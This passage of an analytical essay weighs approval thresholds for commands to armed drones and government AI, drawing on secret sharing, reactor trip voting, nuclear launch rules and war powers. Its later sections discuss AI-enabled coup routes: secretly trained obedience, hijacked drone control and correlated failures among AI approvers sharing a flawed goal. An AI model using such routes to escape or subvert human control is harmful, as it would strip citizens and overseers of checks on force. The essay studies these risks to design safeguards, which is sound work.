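Changing the list of approvers, the closed zone or the permitted targets would always take five approvals, to prevent a takeover like the one at Drift.

The figures below again assume that each official is corrupt 5% of the time and unavailable 10% of the time. The last row uses the earlier average response time of two minutes and assumes that all seven officials are alive and willing.

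| | Five approvals | Three approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate command passes | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
| Legitimate command blocked | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| Legitimate command blocked after two deaths | 41% | 0.86% |
| Approved within three minutes | 81% | 99% |

Lowering the requirement from five approvals to three makes an illegitimate air-defence command about 600 times as likely to get enough approvals, though the radar check should stop some of these commands. Requiring three still gives a lower expected loss than requiring five if κ for such commands is below about 7. That limit would rise to about 107 if every attack began by killing two officials. Requiring four approvals would be slightly better than requiring three if κ = 1 and everyone were alive, but after two deaths a four-approval requirement would fail 8.1% of the time.

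The limits also reduce what a plotter could do with three corrupt officials. They might lure a rival's plane into the closed zone and shoot it down, but they couldn't send drones against parliament. If a president provoked a missile attack, as the court found Yoon had tried to do, three officials could defend the city, but the president would still need five approvals to use force against his opponents.

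But if gunmen killed two officials and attacked the capital, an order to defend it on the ground would still need five approvals and would fail 41% of the time.

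## Requiring approvers from separate institutions

Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, a president can send the drones against protesters if the defence minister, the attorney general and the army's commander approve. All three work in the executive branch, which he heads, and may owe him their jobs. A rule can prevent this by specifying which officials must approve as well as how many. It could require approval from two of these three executive officials and one of the other two approvers, the judge or the leader of the opposition.

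In cryptography, an access structure is the full list of groups that can authorize an action. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, credit Ito, Saito and Nishizeki with a general method, published in 1987, for splitting a secret according to any such list. The only condition is that adding a person to an authorized group never makes the group unauthorized.

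Rules that require approvals from several separate groups are called compartmented. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, gives the example of a treaty that requires two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team to agree before an action can begin. Extra approvals from one team cannot make up for missing approvals from the other.

### Which groups can authorize or block

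A milder rule would accept any three approvals as long as one comes from an outsider. The table compares it with the plain and compartmented rules, again assuming for illustration that each official has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unavailable. The fourth row adds a 2% chance that the president controls all three executives at once.

| | Any three of five | Any three, including an outsider | Two executives and one outsider |
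|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest authorizing groups | 10 trios | 9 trios | 6 trios |
| Smallest blocking groups | 10 trios | 1 pair, 7 trios | 4 pairs |
| Illegitimate command passes | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| The same, if the president may control all three executives | 2.1% | 0.30% | 0.26% |
| Legitimate command blocked | 0.86% | 1.6% | 3.8% |

If officials are corrupted independently, the institutions they come from hardly matter. But if one person can corrupt the executives together, requiring an outsider's approval makes an illegitimate command about one-seventh as likely to pass. With that 2% risk, the outsider is worth requiring once κ exceeds about 0.4. Also requiring two executives is worthwhile only when κ exceeds about 66, because it adds little safety and lets any two executives block a command.

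Weighted votes can produce the milder rule if each executive gets two votes, each outsider gets three, and a command needs seven. No weights can produce the compartmented rule. It accepts two executives with an outsider but rejects three executives, so an outsider's vote would have to count for more than an executive's. But it also rejects one executive with two outsiders, so an executive's vote would have to count for more than an outsider's. Benaloh and Leichter proved a similar result for a rule that accepts either A with B or C with D.

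They split the key in stages. Suppose the key is 7, in arithmetic that returns to 0 after 10. The person setting up the scheme picks 4 at random as one part and sets the other to 3, so that the parts add up to 7. The executives share the 4 under a 2-of-3 rule, and each outsider gets a copy of the 3.

More elaborate designs can go wrong. In *Cryptanalysis of a Class of Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026) broke a compartmented scheme that other researchers had presented earlier that year. Its designers had published extra numbers to help the compartments combine their shares, but didn't account for all of them in their security analysis. With those numbers, any group that met the overall threshold could recover the secret, whichever compartments its members came from. The three executives could therefore have obtained the command key without an outsider. A program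 that checks complete signatures against a list of names avoids this particular danger.

### The veto that comes with a required seat

If every command needs an outsider's approval, the two outsiders can together block any command. An enemy who wants to stop the country from defending itself then needs to kill only those two people instead of three, because the three surviving executives can't approve a command on their own.

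Requiring one particular person's approval can block even more commands. If the judge were the only outsider, a rule requiring approval from her and two of the three executives would block 13% of legitimate commands. Allowing alternates from her institution would reduce this risk. The law could also require an outsider only for domestic deployments, which can usually wait.

### What makes an approver independent

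Separate job titles don't make approvers independent. A useful test is whether any single event could give a plotter two approvals at once. If the president also controlled the judge, all three rules in the table would pass illegitimate commands about 2.1% of the time. A shared party leader, or one person with the power to dismiss both officials, could have the same effect.

Officials from different branches may still rely on the same intelligence briefing, so one false report can mislead them all, as one false display misled the signers at Bybit. At least one outside approver therefore needs her own staff with access to the original reports.

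Secrecy makes it harder to require approvers from separate institutions. An outsider can't read classified reports without a security clearance, and if the executive decides who gets one, it can exclude any outsider it dislikes.

### A court that approves surveillance

American intelligence agencies already need approval from a separate branch of government for some surveillance. In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to rule on requests to wiretap or search suspected foreign agents, mainly inside the United States. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the attorney general to approve an application before a judge can grant it.

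The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 judges, who also sit on ordinary federal courts. One is on duty each week. The court's staff don't tell the government who the next duty judge is until it has submitted its applications, so the government can't wait for a lenient judge. A command quorum could also rotate its judges and withhold the next judge's name until a command has been submitted for approval. But one person, the Chief Justice, picks all 11 of the court's judges.

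The government normally has to submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance immediately if he informs a judge, but must apply within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance stops and the government generally can't use what it collected as evidence.

Even the emergency route can be slow. In 2006 the attorney general called it "cumbersome and burdensome", in remarks that the blog Daily Kos reproduced. National Security Agency officials, the agency's lawyers and Justice Department lawyers all had to review a request before it reached him. These reviews all took place inside the executive branch, and the judge ruled only after the surveillance had started.

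The court's final approval figures can hide disagreement, because judges review drafts first and the government often revises or withdraws a draft after an objection. In 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, according to the Department of Justice (2026), which seems to support critics who have called it a rubber stamp. But of the 257 drafts that year, which also included requests for physical searches, judges modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, a total of 39%. A command quorum should likewise record orders that a leader dropped because an approver objected.

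The judges' greatest weakness is that they depend on the applicant for facts. They usually hear only the government's side, and the statute tells them to rule on the facts it submits, so they can approve the FBI's mistakes even though they don't owe the FBI their jobs. After an audit of 29 applications that the court had approved, the Justice Department reported 209 errors in them, four of which it considered material, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Audit Report*. Lucas reported for NPR that an earlier review had found 17 significant errors or omissions in the application to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

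The court can appoint outside experts to challenge the government's case, though it notes that this can prolong a review. A judge who must approve a drone deployment within an hour would have little time to hear from an expert.

### One key for each government

Until 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 American Thor nuclear missiles that the Royal Air Force operated in England. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. A 1958 agreement required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch.

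Neither government could dismiss the other's officer, so the two key holders were more independent than two ministers in the same cabinet. But the rule was 2-of-2, so losing contact with either capital could have prevented a launch. The missiles stood above ground and took about 15 minutes to prepare, which left little time to resolve a disagreement during an attack. Anyone who captured a launch site might have seized both keys despite the separation of control. Neither government ever ordered a launch, so nobody knows whether both officers would have turned their keys in time.

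### Other officials' consent to nuclear first use

According to War on the Rocks, many nuclear-armed countries give a defence chief or the head of the general staff an important role in authorizing nuclear use, but the United States does not. In *The President and the Bomb*, Betts and Waxman (2018) propose requiring the defence secretary and the attorney general to agree to any launch order that is not a response to an enemy nuclear attack. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), the secretary would certify that the order came from the president and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

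The president chooses both officials and can fire them, so this is weak protection against a determined president. In October 1973, the attorney general and his deputy both refused Richard Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him, and both left office. The next official in line carried out the order the same evening. But the refusals made the conflict public, and a delay of a few hours could matter more before a nuclear strike.

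Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed bills that would involve Congress instead. According to Whitlark (2019), the bills would let the president use nuclear weapons only after determining that an enemy had launched a nuclear attack, or after Congress had declared war and expressly authorized nuclear use. When Markey and Lieu reintroduced the bills in January 2019, they had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate.

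Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman crew member, saw a gap in relying on a congressional declaration of war. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, he pointed out that a war can last for years, and a president might make a disastrous decision to use nuclear weapons long after Congress had declared it. Requiring the attorney general's consent would add a check on the strike itself.

Opponents raise three main objections:

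- **Speed.** Betts and Waxman answer the usual objection about delay by exempting responses to an enemy attack. Their rule would still slow a strike on an enemy who was about to launch. The exemption also creates a risk, because a president who believed a false alarm could avoid the other approvers.
- **Deterrence.** A CSIS brief records the worry that a more complicated procedure would make American threats less credible to enemies and allies. This applies mainly to threats to use nuclear weapons first, since retaliation would need no additional consent.
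- **Presidential power.** The Congressional Research Service describes launch authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, which would be easier for Congress to change.

Betts and Waxman argue that their rule would also strengthen the president's power. Officers who doubt an order might refuse it, but two certificates would reassure them that it was genuine and lawful. The certificates would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to insert a false order. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that sole authority is meant to guard against rogue commanders. Adding approvers wouldn't remove that protection, because a launch would still need the president's order.

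*A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) examines how each president dealt with the authority to use nuclear weapons. Most were horrified by the war plans and tried to avoid using the weapons. They consulted advisers but did not always take their advice. This suggests that a second approver would rarely have had an order to veto, but it is weak evidence about a less restrained future president.

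Congress had not passed any such law by early 2022, according to Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022). A Pentagon report in 2024 reaffirmed the president's sole authority.

### Constitutional limits in the United States and Germany

The US Constitution would probably prevent the leader of the opposition in Congress from serving as an approver. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't reverse an executive decision by a vote of one chamber, but has to pass a bill and send it to the president. In a 1991 case about Washington's airports, the Court struck down a review board of nine members of Congress who could veto the airport authority's decisions. It reasoned that members of Congress could not hold the veto if it was an executive power, and had to pass a law to use it if it was a legislative one.

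Judges can more easily serve as approvers, but only on legal questions. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court repeated the general rule that Congress can't give federal judges executive duties that are not judicial in nature. Lower courts have upheld the surveillance court, whose judges decide whether an application meets conditions set by law. By analogy, Congress might be able to require a judge to find that a domestic drone deployment meets the conditions in a statute, but it would have more difficulty requiring her to decide whether the deployment was wise.

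Cabinet officials could approve commands without holding offices in two branches, but Congress would struggle to protect them from dismissal by the president. *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) held that the president must be able to remove the single head of a powerful executive agency at will. American law therefore makes it easiest to appoint the approvers who depend most on the president.

Germany gives its parliament a much stronger role. In 1994 its Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's approval, normally in advance, to send armed forces on operations abroad. If the danger is imminent, the government can act first, but must ask for approval without delay and withdraw the troops if the Bundestag refuses. The approval is less independent than it looks because a German government usually has a majority in the Bundestag.

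The emergency exception also means that a short operation may never need the Bundestag's approval. In 2015 the court considered a military evacuation from Libya that had ended before the Bundestag could vote, and ruled that the government did not have to seek approval afterwards. Armed drones could often finish an operation just as quickly.

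## Different thresholds for starting and for stopping

The Bundestag uses the same kind of vote to approve a military operation and to bring the troops home. A command quorum can instead set different thresholds for starting and stopping, as designers of dangerous machinery often do. A factory press may start only when the operator pushes two buttons at once, one with each hand, but stop when anyone presses the red stop button.

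Starting an operation takes m_s approvals, and halting it takes m_h. The usual reason for making m_h smaller than m_s is that drones sitting at their base do less harm than drones attacking the wrong people. Minuteman crews have a version of this rule, in which one launch centre can inhibit a launch, though several others can override the inhibition.

### Five to start, two to halt

Suppose seven officials control the army's drones, with five approvals needed to start an operation and two to halt it. Any three officials can prevent a start by withholding approval. Preventing a halt takes six, because any two remaining officials could order it. An official's absence makes a start harder but doesn't halt an operation already under way, since a halt also needs approvals.

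If starting an operation takes five officials and stopping it takes two, then two officials can stop an operation they could not have kept from starting. When five support a deployment and two oppose it, the order passes, but the two opponents can halt it at once. To keep running, an operation needs five supporters and at most one active opponent.

The table uses the same illustrative chances as before, 5% that each official is corrupt and 10% that each is unavailable.

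| Approvals needed to halt | Corrupt officials can halt a lawful operation | Too few officials available to halt a mistaken one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

On these figures, three is a better halt threshold than two unless failures to halt are more than about 240 times as bad as false halts. But the last column applies only if every available official wants to stop, as they might after learning that the drones have gone to the wrong street. If five corrupt officials started the operation, only two people want to stop it. They can do so with a halt threshold of two whenever both are available, which is 81% of the time, but they can never do so with a threshold of three.

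### Repeated halts and restarts

The five corrupt officials could start the operation again. Using the earlier average response time of two minutes per official, the two opponents need an average of three minutes to halt the drones, because both must sign. A restart needs all five supporters and takes an average of 4.6 minutes. The drones would start and stop about eight times an hour and be active 40% of the time. The opponents would not have prevented the deployment, and if it was lawful, a patrol that stops every few minutes would protect nobody.

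If m_s + m_h is no more than n, a group large enough to start the system and a group large enough to halt it can have no members in common, so they can keep reversing each other. If the sum is greater than n, the two groups must overlap, and the cycle continues only if someone signs both the start and halt commands. With seven members, requiring five signatures to start and three to halt guarantees this overlap. It also lets any group that could have blocked the start halt the system.

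A designer who still wants two officials to be able to stop the drones can make the halt temporary. It could last 30 minutes, after which five approvals would restart the operation, and each official could sign only one halt per order. Two opponents could then delay a deployment long enough to alert a court, but they couldn't end it. If restarting took six approvals, the two could block it permanently.

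### Shutdown voting in nuclear reactors

Industrial protection systems provide the best measurements of how halt thresholds perform. In a nuclear reactor, sensors monitor quantities such as pressure and power. When enough of their readings cross a limit, the protection system cuts the current that holds up the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Engineers call this a trip.

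The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trains its staff with a manual that explains why designers moved to four sensors. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008) compares three voting rules:

- **One-of-two:** Either sensor can trip the reactor, so one dead sensor doesn't prevent a needed trip. But one false signal causes an unnecessary trip, and testing one sensor leaves only the other on duty.
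- **Two-of-three:** One faulty sensor can neither cause a false trip nor prevent a needed one. To test a sensor, however, staff set it to "tripped", and one false signal from either of the others then completes the vote.
- **Two-of-four:** Staff can bypass one sensor for testing, and the other three still vote under a two-of-three rule.

The trade-off is the same as for approvers. Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that if a system trips when k of its n elements signal, avoiding a false trip requires at least n − k + 1 elements not to signal falsely. That number is also the size of a blocking set.

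Simplified figures from PTQ (2024), a refining industry magazine, show how much each rule gains and loses. Each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous condition and gives one false signal in 100 years. The last row extends the magazine's formulas to four sensors.

| Rule | Needed shutdown missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1 in 100 years |
| One-of-two | 0.013% | 1 in 50 years |
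| Two-of-two | 2% | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Two-of-three | 0.04% | 1 in about 3,300 years |
| Two-of-four | 0.0008% | 1 in about 1,700 years |

Moving from one-of-two to two-of-three triples the chance of a missed shutdown but makes false shutdowns more than 60 times rarer. These figures assume that sensors fail independently, which experience with real reactors shows is misleading. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) estimated in *Reliability Study* that the protection systems of Westinghouse reactors would fail about 2.2 times in 100,000 attempts if no operator intervened. Common-cause failures accounted for about 95% of that probability. The largest contributor was two circuit cards failing together, which would stop the system from acting however many sensors had voted for a shutdown. For another manufacturer's reactors, the *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*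 attributes about 99% of the failure probability to common causes.

Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips from 1984 to 1995 without a complete failure of the protection system. By itself, that record supports only an estimate of 27 failures in 100,000 trips, about 12 times the estimate based on data from individual parts. The lower estimate depends on the model used to combine those data.

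Automatic shutdown failed twice within four days at the Salem plant in February 1983. Both of the reactor's trip breakers stayed closed because poor maintenance had worn out their relays, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time. Eide and colleagues calculated that a manual trip reduces the chance of failure by about 75%, mainly because the operator's signal bypasses the two circuit cards. Similarly, a separate way to halt drones, such as a switch at the base, may help more than adding another official on the same network.

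False trips can be dangerous too. On 3 August 1979, staff at Turkey Point in Florida were testing one sensor channel when a voltage spike on a second channel completed a two-of-three vote. The false trip led to a loss of outside power, and the plant's other reactor then tripped, according to NRC's *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979). Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the plant still needs power for cooling.

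The NRC weighed both risks when Westinghouse proposed testing sensor channels every three months instead of every month. In *Issue 112*, the NRC expected the change to make a core melt after a missed trip more likely and a core melt after a false trip less likely. It accepted the proposal with limitations. In other industries, a safety standard requires designers to specify a rate of false trips, but Ye (2020) observes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that engineers are often preoccupied with missed trips.

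False halts would be a greater danger for a command quorum than for a system of sensors, because a saboteur can wait until an attack begins to cause one, while a faulty sensor gives its false signal at a random moment.

### American wars are easier to start than to stop

US war powers make it easier to start an attack than to stop one. In practice a president can order an attack alone, but if he vetoes Congress's decision to stop it, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. South Korea's president could likewise declare martial law on his own authority, but forcing him to lift it required the votes of 151 lawmakers.

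The War Powers Resolution of 1973 was meant to make it easier to stop a war. Under section 5(c), the president had to withdraw forces from unauthorized hostilities if simple majorities in both chambers passed a concurrent resolution, which he can't veto. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress must act through bills that go to the president. Although the case wasn't about war, most lawyers think the ruling makes section 5(c) unconstitutional too, according to *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026).

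Congress responded in 1983 by creating a fast procedure in the Senate for joint resolutions, which have the force of law but which the president can veto. President Trump vetoed two of them, on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020. The Senate's votes to override him, 53 to 45 and 49 to 44, fell short of the required two-thirds.

Congress used the older procedure during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The House passed a concurrent resolution to end hostilities by 215 votes to 208 on 3 June, and the Senate agreed by 50 to 48 on 23 June. No such resolution had passed both chambers before, according to The Standard's *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution*. Administration officials argued that these resolutions are unconstitutional, according to Defense One's *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran* (2026), and the war continued.

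The 1973 law also sets a 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities. When the limit arrived on 1 May, Trump declared that a ceasefire had "terminated" the hostilities, although attacks and a blockade of Iranian ports continued. He later declared the ceasefire over and resumed bombing. The administration seems to treat the new strikes as separate hostilities with their own 60 days, according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*. A command quorum would have the same weakness if each restart counted as a new order, so a restarted operation should keep the original order's expiry time.

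In July the House voted a second time to halt the war, but the Senate rejected a similar measure (Associated Press, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). The Senate rejected another by 49 to 50 on 24 September (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, but they will still be far short of the votes to override a veto, according to Anderson's *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026).

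The June resolution may still have legal effects. Presidents have argued that Congress accepted earlier unauthorized uses of force by not objecting, and Anderson thinks a resolution weakens that argument. A resolution may also make courts more willing to hear a case.

Just Security favours bills that would automatically cut off money for unauthorized offensive operations and shorten the 60-day limit to 20 days. Congress would then have to vote to continue a war, because the money would otherwise stop. An approval that expires has the same effect in a command quorum.

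Opponents argue that the resolutions encourage America's enemies and intrude on the president's role as commander in chief. A low threshold for stopping a war could also make policy unstable. In the Senate, one resolution won by two votes in June, but a different resolution lost by one vote in September.

### When halting is not the safe choice

Even the U.S. Congress made exceptions when it tried to halt military action. *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026) exempts forces needed to defend the United States or its partners from imminent attack. A Senate version would have let American forces keep intercepting Iranian retaliation against other countries.

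A low halt threshold puts a whole city at risk if it lets two officials switch off the air defences while missiles are approaching. Air defence could instead require three approvals to start and five to stand down. The chance that enough officials are corrupt to switch it off would then fall from 4.4% to 0.0006%. But if three plotters used the defences to shoot at a rival's plane, the other four officials couldn't order a stand-down. To guard against this, any one official could have the power to hold fire on a single aircraft, but only once per attack, so that a saboteur couldn't let every missile through.

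Halting in the middle of an operation can also be dangerous. Suppose drones are protecting soldiers as they cross a bridge. If the drones stop when half the soldiers are across, the enemy can attack both groups. Unless the drones themselves are causing harm, they should protect the crossing until it is finished and then leave.

An attacker may also want a halt. Reactors shut down if their protection system loses power, so anyone who can cut that power can shut them down. Similarly, if drones stop when they lose contact, a plotter can disable them by cutting their communications.

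### Pausing, withdrawing and shutting down

These cases call for different kinds of halt. A pause stops the use of force for a short time. A return to a safe state ends the operation in an orderly way, and a permanent shutdown disables the system until technicians restore it. For seven officials, the thresholds could be:

| Kind of halt | Domestic deployment | Air defence | To resume |
|---|---|---|---|
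| Pause | Any two, for 30 minutes | Any one, for a single target | Five for a deployment; three to release a target |
| Return to a safe state | Any three | Any five | A new order, with five approvals for a deployment or three for air defence |
| Permanent shutdown | Any five | Any five | Five approvals and a technical inspection |

A pause needs few approvals because a short one does little harm if it is mistaken, while a permanent shutdown needs many because it might be impossible to reverse before the next attack. Waiting for five signatures would be too slow if a faulty machine were already firing at civilians, so the crew at the base should also have a physical stop switch that works without the network.

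When a fault caused the halt, enough signatures should not be the only requirement for resuming. At Salem, the NRC dealt with the plant's own problems before the reactor restarted. Officials who restart drones after a pause should likewise have to see why their colleagues stopped the drones and what has changed since. But they should not need the consent of the colleagues who ordered the pause, because any two officials could then end an operation by pausing it and refusing to let it resume.

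## Rules and proposals for authorizing commands to government AI

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and all of them needed people to carry them out. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought argue that this need protects democracies. Plotters have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other units from intervening. But soldiers in mature democracies rarely join coups, partly because they are loyal to democratic institutions and partly because they expect their comrades to be.

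A leader's need for soldiers' cooperation acts as an informal quorum. No law names its members or sets its threshold, but a leader whom too few soldiers obey can't seize power. According to CSIS, a strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people. At that rate, a thousand simultaneous strikes would take 3,000 to 6,000 people. Software that directs thousands of drones could carry out the same strikes on one person's order, which would reduce the informal quorum to one if the software accepts orders only from that person.

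A formal command quorum restores only part of this protection. Instead of thousands of soldiers, a president would have to persuade perhaps five officials whose identities he would know.

### Proposals to divide control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest two ways to stop one person from commanding too much force. An army could leave each small group of autonomous weapons under a junior officer, so that a general could use a large force only through human subordinates. Or it could let a large force act as one but require several people to approve its orders. Bigger changes in strategy would need more approvals, and a court might have a veto. They don't propose specific numbers. A later Forethought post also suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person may command and geofencing weapons so that they don't work outside a set area.

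Limiting the number of drones each officer controls can work well for both safety and liveness. Suppose 50 officers each control 200 drones and a coup needs 2,000, so a plotter must win over ten officers. If each officer is independently corrupt with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least ten are corrupt is about 0.016%, compared with 0.12% for at least three of five officials. Yet 41 officers would have to refuse in order to block a lawful deployment of the same size. The independence assumption is weak, because all 50 officers have the same superiors and the army has trained them to obey.

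Forethought accepts that such rules may slow the military's adoption of AI, and that "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition". CSIS argues that indefinite caution also has a downside, because Russia is already learning from the fully autonomous drones it uses in Ukraine. This objection is stronger against slow testing and purchasing than against requiring a quorum for a few dangerous commands.

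A powerful leader could also abolish the rules. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that he couldn't remove all of them alone, since a government can't, for example, rewrite an AI company's terms of service by itself. Events in 2026 weaken this reply. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. In June the White House issued memorandum NSPM-11, which requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, with temporary exceptions. Under that policy, no company may have the power to block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on, which seems to rule out giving a supplier a veto.

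Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe four routes to a military coup, and a quorum helps against only the one in which the machines openly obey one leader. It doesn't help if a developer has secretly trained the machines to obey him, a hacker takes control of them, or someone builds a private robot army, because none of these plotters needs approval.

### What the rules required in late 2026

No published American or British rule appears to set an m-of-n threshold for military commands to an AI system. The usual legal terms don't specify how many people must approve a command. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites standard definitions that sort weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop". A weapon with a human in the loop needs someone's approval to fire, one with a human on the loop can fire without approval but an operator can override it, and one with humans out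 of the loop fires without human involvement.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment over the use of force. It also requires three officials to review new weapons, but this review doesn't cover commands. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that officials can waive the reviews for "urgent military need", and that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. By law, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. These laws don't give Congress a vote on commands.

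NSPM-11 makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI, as Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memo also ordered a classified annex, which could contain a quorum threshold.

The Cove, an Australian army website, lists three policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, a requirement that one person could satisfy.

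The closest rule in civilian law is in the European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on street cameras, before an authority acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control if it would be disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it.

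**Pledges on nuclear weapons.** Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. No court can enforce these promises. A US defence law of December 2024 also states a national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear order. Having one person in control could satisfy the pledges, although existing rules for launch crews are stricter and require two.

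Liang reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither version had become law by early December 2026, and Liang mentions no minimum number of approvers in either. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

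The Pentagon is combining its drone operations under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A later memo set deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). If one headquarters directs most armed drones, a limit on each person's share becomes more important. The Senate draft proposes a similar command that would train and equip such forces but use them only through other commands, which would keep control more divided.

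### When one order leads to thousands of actions

Five officials might approve an order to "secure the capital" without foreseeing the hundreds of strikes that the software then plans. If the drones all run copies of the same model, they may all misread the order in the same way at once, whereas a human battalion is more likely to include someone who asks what the order means.

One remedy is to require fresh approval as the consequences build up. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (completely irreversible), and when the total reaches a limit, the system pauses until a human approves more. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a limit of 5 each but only 25 as a group, so they must stop before all of them have reached their own limits. Sahoo has the commander set and renew the budget,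 but a quorum could do it instead.

The scenario uses invented numbers, so it shows how the rule would operate but not whether it would work in battle. Sahoo also warns of "denial-of-governance", in which an enemy feeds the system false data to make it restrict itself.

An article from the Modern War Institute instead proposes assessing each action and requiring a human to approve any that risks irreversible harm. This protects better against a single terrible strike but needs more human decisions during a large attack.

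### Using AI models as approvers

People may take minutes to approve a command, while AI models could do so in seconds. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes having several models make important decisions and check one another. Tolerating f Byzantine faults requires 3f + 1 models, so a group of four can tolerate one faulty model. All four receive the same information and vote much as computers do under PBFT, and the system acts when three agree.

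Running four models takes about four times as much computing as running one, and the voting adds delay. Voting works only if the models don't all make the same mistake, so deVadoss and Artzt recommend using models with different designs, training data and suppliers. They cite the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running identical software and a fifth running independently written software in case the shared program had a bug.

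DeVadoss and Artzt report no experiments, so their work does not show how quickly the models would agree, how often they would fail together, or whether they can recognize an unlawful order. Li and Hai measured strong correlations between models, which suggests that joint failures could be common. DeVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that models with the same flawed goal could all agree on a bad decision. If one department trains every model, it may also control every vote.

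Their rule also needs care when votes are split. With five models, they suggest acting once three or four agree, but if one model may be faulty, preventing contradictory decisions requires four to agree. In their driverless-car example, four models identify an object in the road as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, so the car drives on. An armed drone should perhaps pause after one such warning, even though some warnings would be false alarms.

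### Three illustrative designs

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong command would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how soon it must take effect. An unarmed patrol does little harm and can turn back, so one approver and a log may be enough. Thresholds for the three commands below are harder to set. Suppose seven officials share control: the defence minister, the attorney general, the army's commander, two judges from different courts, the speaker of parliament and the leader of the opposition. Some constitutions, including America's, would require different people.

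| | Armed drones against people at home | Intercepting missiles | Changing the system's loyalties or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Could end democratic government | Could destroy an airliner | Could put every later command in the wrong hands |
| Reversible? | Drones can return, but deaths are permanent | No | Perhaps not, if the new rules prevent it |
| Deadline | Usually hours | Minutes or seconds | Usually weeks |
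| Threshold | Five of seven | Three of seven, for a limited time and area | Six of seven, then a 14-day wait |
| Fallback | Alternates, then police and human soldiers | A duty officer, for ten minutes | Keep the old version running |
| Halt | Two can pause; three can recall | One can spare a single target; five can stand down | Two can cancel during the wait; three can restore the old version afterwards |
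| Assumption that could overturn it | Human forces can cope without the drones | The airspace is closed to other aircraft | Inspectors can tell what a new version will do |

#### Armed drones against people at home

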